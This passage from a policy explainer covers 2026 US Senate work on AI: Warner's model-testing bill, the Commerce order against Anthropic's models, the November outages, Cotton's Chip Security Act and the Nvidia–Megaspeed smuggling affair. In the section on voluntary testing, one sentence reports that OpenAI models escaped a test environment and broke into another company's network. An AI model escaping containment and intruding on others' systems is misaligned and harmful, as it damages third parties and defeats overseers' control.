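His route did not produce a law quickly either. On the day he objected, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. A draft from Senate negotiators, probably of that bill, went further than S. 5061 in one respect by letting the government block unsafe models. It would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

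### Voluntary testing and state laws

Warner objects to overriding state AI laws. In his office's *Warner Statement on the White House’s AI Legislative Framework*, he pointed out that the Senate had rejected the administration's previous attempt by 99 votes to 1. He thought the White House plan had some good elements but little substance, and called it "worse than silent" on AI-made disinformation. He said the administration was itself using and encouraging deepfakes.

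He complains that companies can't predict federal testing. In June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to submit models for cybersecurity review up to 30 days before release. According to Fortune (2026), the administration said on August 3 that it had finished the framework for these reviews, but it didn't disclose the contents.

A day later, Warner and four other Democrats wrote to six officials, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) reproduces the letter. On June 12, the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone within hours. The department lifted its last restrictions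 on June 30 after private negotiations.

The senators accepted that the government might have had a real security concern. They also wanted it to act on dangerous models, citing a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network. But they argued that customers who could lose an American model without notice would turn to Chinese ones. Their evidence included the share price of a Chinese AI lab, which roughly doubled after the June 12 order. That rise shows what investors expected, but it is weak evidence of whether customers switched.

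The senators asked for published standards, notice to affected companies, and a chance for them to present evidence and appeal. They concluded that a predictable system would need a law. S. 5061, which Warner had introduced two weeks earlier, doesn't yet meet these requests, because it has no procedure for companies to dispute the NSA's results. It would at least apply the same 21-day rule to every developer of a covered model.

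### The November outages

In mid-November 2026 a series of network failures hit banks, technology companies and government systems. On November 13 aviation regulators stopped all flights nationwide after a communications outage. Warner said on November 17 that he saw no sign of a cyberattack or foreign interference. His explanation, according to IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026), was that AI was finding flaws in many systems at unprecedented speed, so businesses and agencies had to install fixes quickly and sometimes all at once. He said systems not designed for such rapid changes could fail.

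He called this assessment preliminary and gave no technical findings. *Top Dem senator says AI is contributing to outages* (Hagstrom, 2026) contrasted his view with that of Rubio, who insisted there was "no evidence" that the incidents were connected. Both men could be right, because separate organizations might each have been rushing to install different fixes, with no attacker or shared fault behind the failures. *Clayton says public should expect tech disruptions amid upgrades but remain ‘resilient’* (Parks, 2026) reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, later told the public to expect more disruptions from updates to AI models and computing systems.

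Warner used the outages to argue again for federal regulation. He now wanted a law requiring companies to disclose AI vulnerabilities, according to Walsh (2026), in *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are*. The incident reporting in S. 5061, by contrast, was voluntary.

### What the authorization acts require

The committee's own yearly bill has had more success. The authorization acts for fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026 all contained AI rules and became law as part of the annual defense policy act.

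The act for 2024 gave the director of national intelligence a year to set policies for the AI that spy agencies build or buy. The policies had to cover how to measure a model's performance, when to retrain or retire it, how to audit it and when to test it against attacks. In April 2023 Warner could only ask AI companies about such practices.

The 2025 act established the AI Security Center by law. The NSA had already announced a center of that name in 2023, so the act mainly gave it a firmer legal basis. Its duties include writing guidance on attacks against AI systems and promoting secure use of AI among defense contractors and operators of national security systems. S. 5061 would require companies to deliver their models to the center, whose current role is advisory.

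In the act for 2026, Congress told the center to write a security playbook on protecting advanced AI from theft. AI companies can choose whether to follow it. The act also applied the intelligence agencies' AI policies to publicly available models the agencies use for intelligence work. Across the three acts, Congress accepted that the agencies will use AI, including commercial products, and tried to make them check that it works and is secure.

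Even in these bills, some of the committee leaders' proposals fail. Warner said that the committee had twice approved a provision requiring national security agencies to plan for threats from advanced AI, and that Trump's allies in Congress had blocked it both times. The Senate and House committees each write a version of the authorization bill, and negotiators can drop a provision when they combine the two.

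The committee approved its bill for fiscal year 2027, S. 4615, by 14 votes to 3. At least five of the eight members on the Democratic side must have voted for it, even if all nine Republicans did. The bill includes a provision from Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, on AI and lethal decisions. The three previous acts became law in the second half of December, and the defense policy act is the most likely route for this bill too.

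## How do Rubio, Cotton and Warner want to compete with China in AI?

Marco Rubio, Tom Cotton and Mark Warner have all wanted to keep China from getting the best American AI chips. Rubio also wanted the government to help rebuild American industry. Cotton has concentrated on chip smuggling, and Warner argues that the United States can regulate AI models without falling behind.

### The 2023 hearing and Rubio's industrial policy

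The committee held an open hearing on AI and national security on September 19, 2023. It heard from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist; Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University; and Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute.

Ding doubted that China was as close as many in Washington feared. He thought it was much weaker at spreading new technology through ordinary businesses than at inventing it. If he is right, counts of Chinese research papers and patents exaggerate its strength. LeCun defended the open release of AI models, which lets outsiders study and build on them. Chinese developers can download those models too, so his approach relies on the United States gaining more from openness than its rivals do.

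Warner and Rubio were more concerned about openness. That October, both pressed the Biden administration to act on RISC-V, a free chip-design standard that Chinese companies were using to reduce their dependence on Western technology.

Rubio set out his broader view in a September 2024 report from his Senate office on Made in China 2025, the plan Beijing announced in 2015 to lead in ten advanced industries. He concluded that China had largely succeeded in several of them, including electric vehicles, shipbuilding and high-speed rail. He thought the United States needed its own industrial policy, an unusual position for a Republican.

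### What the Chip Security Act would require

Cotton's main proposal, the Chip Security Act, is narrower. When the Commerce Department licenses a chip export, it relies heavily on what the buyer says about where the chips will go, and it has few ways to check afterwards. Cotton introduced the bill on May 8, 2025, to change that. It covers advanced chips that already need a license and computers containing them, mainly the products in categories 3A090 and 4A090 of the department's control list, which include Nvidia's best data center chips.

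Senator Tom Cotton's bill would give the Commerce Department six months after enactment to require location verification, a technical means of checking where an exported chip is (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America's Adversaries*, 2025). Exporters would have to tell the department's Bureau of Industry and Security if their products had been diverted or if someone had tried to tamper with them.

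Commerce and the Defense Department would also study other security mechanisms for a year. Commerce could then require some of them over the next few years, giving companies time to design them into new chips. The two departments would review the available technology annually for three years. Over the same period, Commerce would recommend ways to make export controls more flexible so that companies could ship to more countries, which gives the industry something in return for accepting the checks.

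The simplest kind of location verification uses the time a signal takes to travel. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Signals cover about 200 kilometers of optical fiber per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way, so the chip is probably within 1,000 kilometers.

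Suppose an exporter sells a chip for use in Singapore, and a smuggler takes it to Shanghai, roughly 3,800 kilometers away. A server in Singapore that contacts the chip over fiber would wait at least 38 milliseconds for a reply. The smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up, and so can't make the chip look closer than it is. A slow reply doesn't prove smuggling, though, because the network may be congested. A disconnected chip won't reply at all, which gives investigators a reason to look for it but doesn't tell them where it is.

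Location verification addresses smuggling but not remote access, and Cotton has complained about both. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data center in Malaysia, and every chip there will pass the test because it is where it should be.

### Security, privacy and cost

Nvidia's strongest objection is about security. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building a backdoor or a kill switch (a way to disable a chip remotely) into chips would give hackers a weakness to exploit. That is a good argument against kill switches, but location verification needs only a signed reply, not the power to turn the chip off. Reber's objection applies more to the mechanisms that Commerce might require later, because the bill doesn't specify them.

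Customers may also dislike having an American company check on their equipment. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over possible backdoors in the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. A timing test reveals a chip's rough location but not the work it is doing, and Cotton's bill would require Commerce to prioritize confidentiality. This may not reassure foreign buyers who distrust the US government, so American companies could still lose some sales because of the rule.

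The claim that tracking would be impractical has weakened. While the industry was opposing the House bill, Nvidia privately told Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who backs it, that the bill's requirements were technically feasible, according to Newsroom America's summary of reporting in *MIT Technology Review*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since said that the company has deployed a product called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. When Nvidia first described its location software in late 2025, it was optional for customers. Smugglers have no reason to install optional software, a gap that a legal requirement would close.

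Cotton says the checks would help exporters. In a letter, he and Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican who leads the House effort, conceded that "no tool is foolproof" but argued that companies could sell with "greater peace of mind" and enter new markets (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Huizenga to Lutnick*, 2026). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, co-sponsored the bill and called it a "commonsense fix" (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Joins Cotton on Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced AI Chips*).

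Other critics think the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, examined the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Rehman has no legal training but quotes the text. Unlike Cotton's original, this version gives Commerce a year, instead of six months, to impose the first requirement and lets the department choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic on-site audits". Location verification by signal would be only one option. Rehman points out that a company can move the evidence if it knows when inspectors are coming.

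### Where the bills stand

Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act by December 7, 2026, but had not passed it. In July, lawmakers had moved to add three export control measures to the annual defense policy act. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports China's objections.

The bills still needed support from Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. He first endorsed them on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the defense bill and that Scott's approval was the last they needed. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, then said that Cotton's export control legislation was "baked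 into" the bill, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

Both houses still had to pass the combined bill, and the president had to sign it. If the final wording follows the March text, Cotton will have won a legal duty to prevent diversion, but Commerce will decide how much checking that involves.

### Cotton's letters to Lutnick

Cotton had meanwhile been asking Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to use his existing powers. On October 13, 2025, Cotton asked the Commerce Department to investigate Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. His letter relied on an investigation of the company that the *New York Times* had published four days earlier (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2025).

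Megaspeed began as part of 7Road, which Cotton described as a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. He wrote that Megaspeed had started receiving billions of dollars' worth of chips after an American company met one of Megaspeed's executives, a former reporter for Chinese state media. These sales came to nearly two percent of the American company's worldwide data center sales the previous year. The chips had moved through a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company under US sanctions, and through nearly empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore. US officials had found some of the chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data center.

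These details were suspicious, but they didn't prove that the chips had reached China. Cotton asked Lutnick to look into Megaspeed's ownership and any ties to American chip companies. He said smugglers were undermining President Trump's policy, and he presented his request as a way to help Trump.

Cotton wrote again with Huizenga on March 20, 2026, after the Justice Department charged employees of the American server maker Super Micro Computer, including a co-founder, with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China. According to the letter, the accused built dummy servers, used hair dryers to remove labels from the real ones, and stuck those labels on the dummies to fool auditors. Cotton and Huizenga wrote as if the charges had been proven, but they had not. If prosecutors are right, the case also gives reason to worry about the March version of the House bill. A dummy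 server with a real label can pass an audit, but it can't produce the signature of the chip it is supposed to contain.

Cotton and Huizenga listed other cases to show that smuggling was widespread. Singapore had raided more than 20 locations and charged three people with falsifying paperwork. Investigators in the United States had broken up a ring that bought chips through front buyers and removed the manufacturer's labels. Megaspeed had imported more than $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware and was under investigation. A US official had said that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's more advanced line.

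The two lawmakers also quoted Lutnick's subordinates, including Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security and had said that the smuggling it caught might be "just the tip of the iceberg". Cotton and Huizenga asked Lutnick to start requiring technical safeguards on advanced chips without waiting for Congress.

### The Nvidia affair and the break with Lutnick

The story became a political scandal in November 2026, when Huang lost his job at Nvidia after reports of extramarital affairs, including one with Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive. US officials say she had contact with a Chinese spy agency, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Nvidia reinstated him later that month after Trump pushed for his return.

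Cotton then publicly criticized Lutnick, telling the *Wall Street Journal* that he had sent "many letters" about Chinese front companies and that Lutnick should have answered them if he wanted Cotton's support (quoted in Krasteva, 2026, *Republican Senator Calls Out Top Trump Goon Over Chip Disaster*). Cotton didn't ask Lutnick to resign or Trump to fire him, but said the administration was acting "a bit late" and that someone needed to catalog the damage. Trump said he still had confidence in Lutnick.

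Huang's return didn't satisfy Cotton. Political Wire's *Tom Cotton Says 'Congress Has Much to Investigate'* (2026) quotes a statement in which he applied Kessler's phrase about the iceberg to Megaspeed. On December 3 he told CNBC that he would follow the investigation even if it led into the Trump administration, according to Raw Story's *'Wow': CNBC host stunned as GOP Senator vows 'vital' new probe* (2026). Three days later he said "something went badly wrong" inside the Commerce Department, and asked why little had happened before the news of Huang's affair. Political Wire's *Tom Cotton Warns Commerce Chief Howard Lutnick* (2026) reports that he also said he didn't want to jump to conclusions about the cause.

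The Banking Committee, which handles export controls, has led the Senate's questioning. Lutnick first agreed to testify on December 10. According to *GOP senator threatens to subpoena Trump Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick* (Hanson, 2026), John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican on the committee, said on December 1 that Lutnick had backed out and that he would vote to subpoena him. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reported that the committee then authorized a subpoena in case Lutnick did not appear voluntarily on December 17.

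### How Nvidia and Lutnick responded

Jensen Huang testified to the Banking Committee on December 3 and publicly admitted for the first time that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, which the company had long denied. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips "to any customer it believed was diverting" them. He also said he had not thought Megaspeed was diverting chips, had never given Alice Huang confidential information and had never believed she was a spy.

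His statement about customers depends on what Nvidia believed at the time, and Nvidia had doubts about Megaspeed. Huang told senators that he learned in 2024 of a US government investigation into Megaspeed. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed didn't want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centers, and in June 2025 it put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list. Cotton had written that Megaspeed stopped ordering after Malaysia and Singapore began cracking down on smuggling that summer. By Huang's account, Nvidia had cut Megaspeed off four months before Cotton's first letter. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

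The 2024 investigation also complicates Cotton's complaint about Lutnick, because someone in the government was already looking at Megaspeed before Cotton asked. This raises the question of what became of that work. Four people familiar with the Commerce Department's enforcement arm told CBS News that dozens of investigations into suspected transfers of Nvidia chips had stalled, according to VoteWiser's *Tom Cotton says Howard Lutnick must answer questions on Nvidia probe*. Lutnick's spokesman called allegations that Lutnick had interfered in cases "completely false", but this doesn't address Cotton's main charge that Lutnick ignored the warnings.

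The public evidence so far supports the claim that smugglers got Nvidia chips into China, and Huang now accepts that claim. The evidence doesn't establish that Megaspeed sent chips there, that Nvidia knowingly helped, or that Lutnick blocked an investigation. Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators so far had no evidence of wrongdoing by Nvidia, and Hanson noted that Kennedy had offered no specific evidence that Commerce knowingly let chips through.

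### The sales that Trump allowed

Smuggling is only part of the problem, because the administration has also allowed some sales. In August 2025 Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China. That December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. Faisal described the H200 as one generation behind Blackwell and said Washington decides on sales case by case.

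Cotton tried to limit the president's discretion. Days before the H200 announcement, he and senators from both parties sponsored the SAFE Chips Act, which would have made Commerce refuse licenses for 30 months for any chips better than those China could already buy. A year later, Banks proposed the AI Overwatch Act, another of the measures meant for the defense bill, to block sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months.

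Huang argues that such bans backfire. He has said that leaving China, the world's largest semiconductor market, would surrender it to Chinese products that can now do much of what Nvidia's do, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*. He has also called worries about military use overblown. But Chinese buyers are willing to pay smugglers for chips, which suggests that domestic chips are not yet a full substitute. Every advanced chip sold to a Chinese AI company also helps it compete with American companies.

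Cotton and Huang disagree about selling chips to China, but they agree that the rest of the world should use American technology. Cotton and Huizenga wrote in March that the world's computing infrastructure "must be built on American technology", and Huang told the Banking Committee almost the same thing in December. A survey for the Ronald Reagan Institute suggests that the public is closer to Cotton on China. In it, 57 percent supported strict limits on selling China the most advanced AI chips, and 36 percent opposed them.

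### Warner on safety and the race with China

Cotton does not appear to have said publicly whether developers should have to test AI models for safety before release. His work on AI has mostly concerned Chinese access to American technology, while Warner has worked on both that and safety testing.

Warner thinks the United States can strengthen AI safety without losing the race with China, according to PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026). Opponents of AI rules often argue that such rules would let China catch up. A few months before Ding testified to Warner's committee in 2023, he, Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Chinese language models were well behind and that regulation would not cause the United States to lose its lead.

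Chinese models have improved a great deal since then, so the argument now depends more on how much a rule would hold back American companies. The 21-day rule in Warner's July bill would cause only a small delay, since a company could use those three weeks for its own final checks. A law that let officials block a release indefinitely could hurt American companies more, though it would also protect better against a dangerous model. Warner also argued in the August letter about Anthropic that unpredictable government action could drive customers to Chinese models.

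Warner and Cotton agree that the administration has been too willing to sell chips to China. Warner joined other Senate Democrats in opposing the 15 percent arrangement in August 2025. After the H200 decision, he complained that the administration was making individual deals without a strategy for getting the world's developers to use American chips and software.

Warner and Cotton have differed more over who is to blame. Warner criticized Trump's policy directly, while Cotton usually presented his proposals as a way to help the president and directed his complaints at the Commerce Department. Cotton's approach became harder after Trump defended both Lutnick and Huang. Huang testified that Trump had called him twice while he was out of his job at Nvidia, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the company's board about his return.
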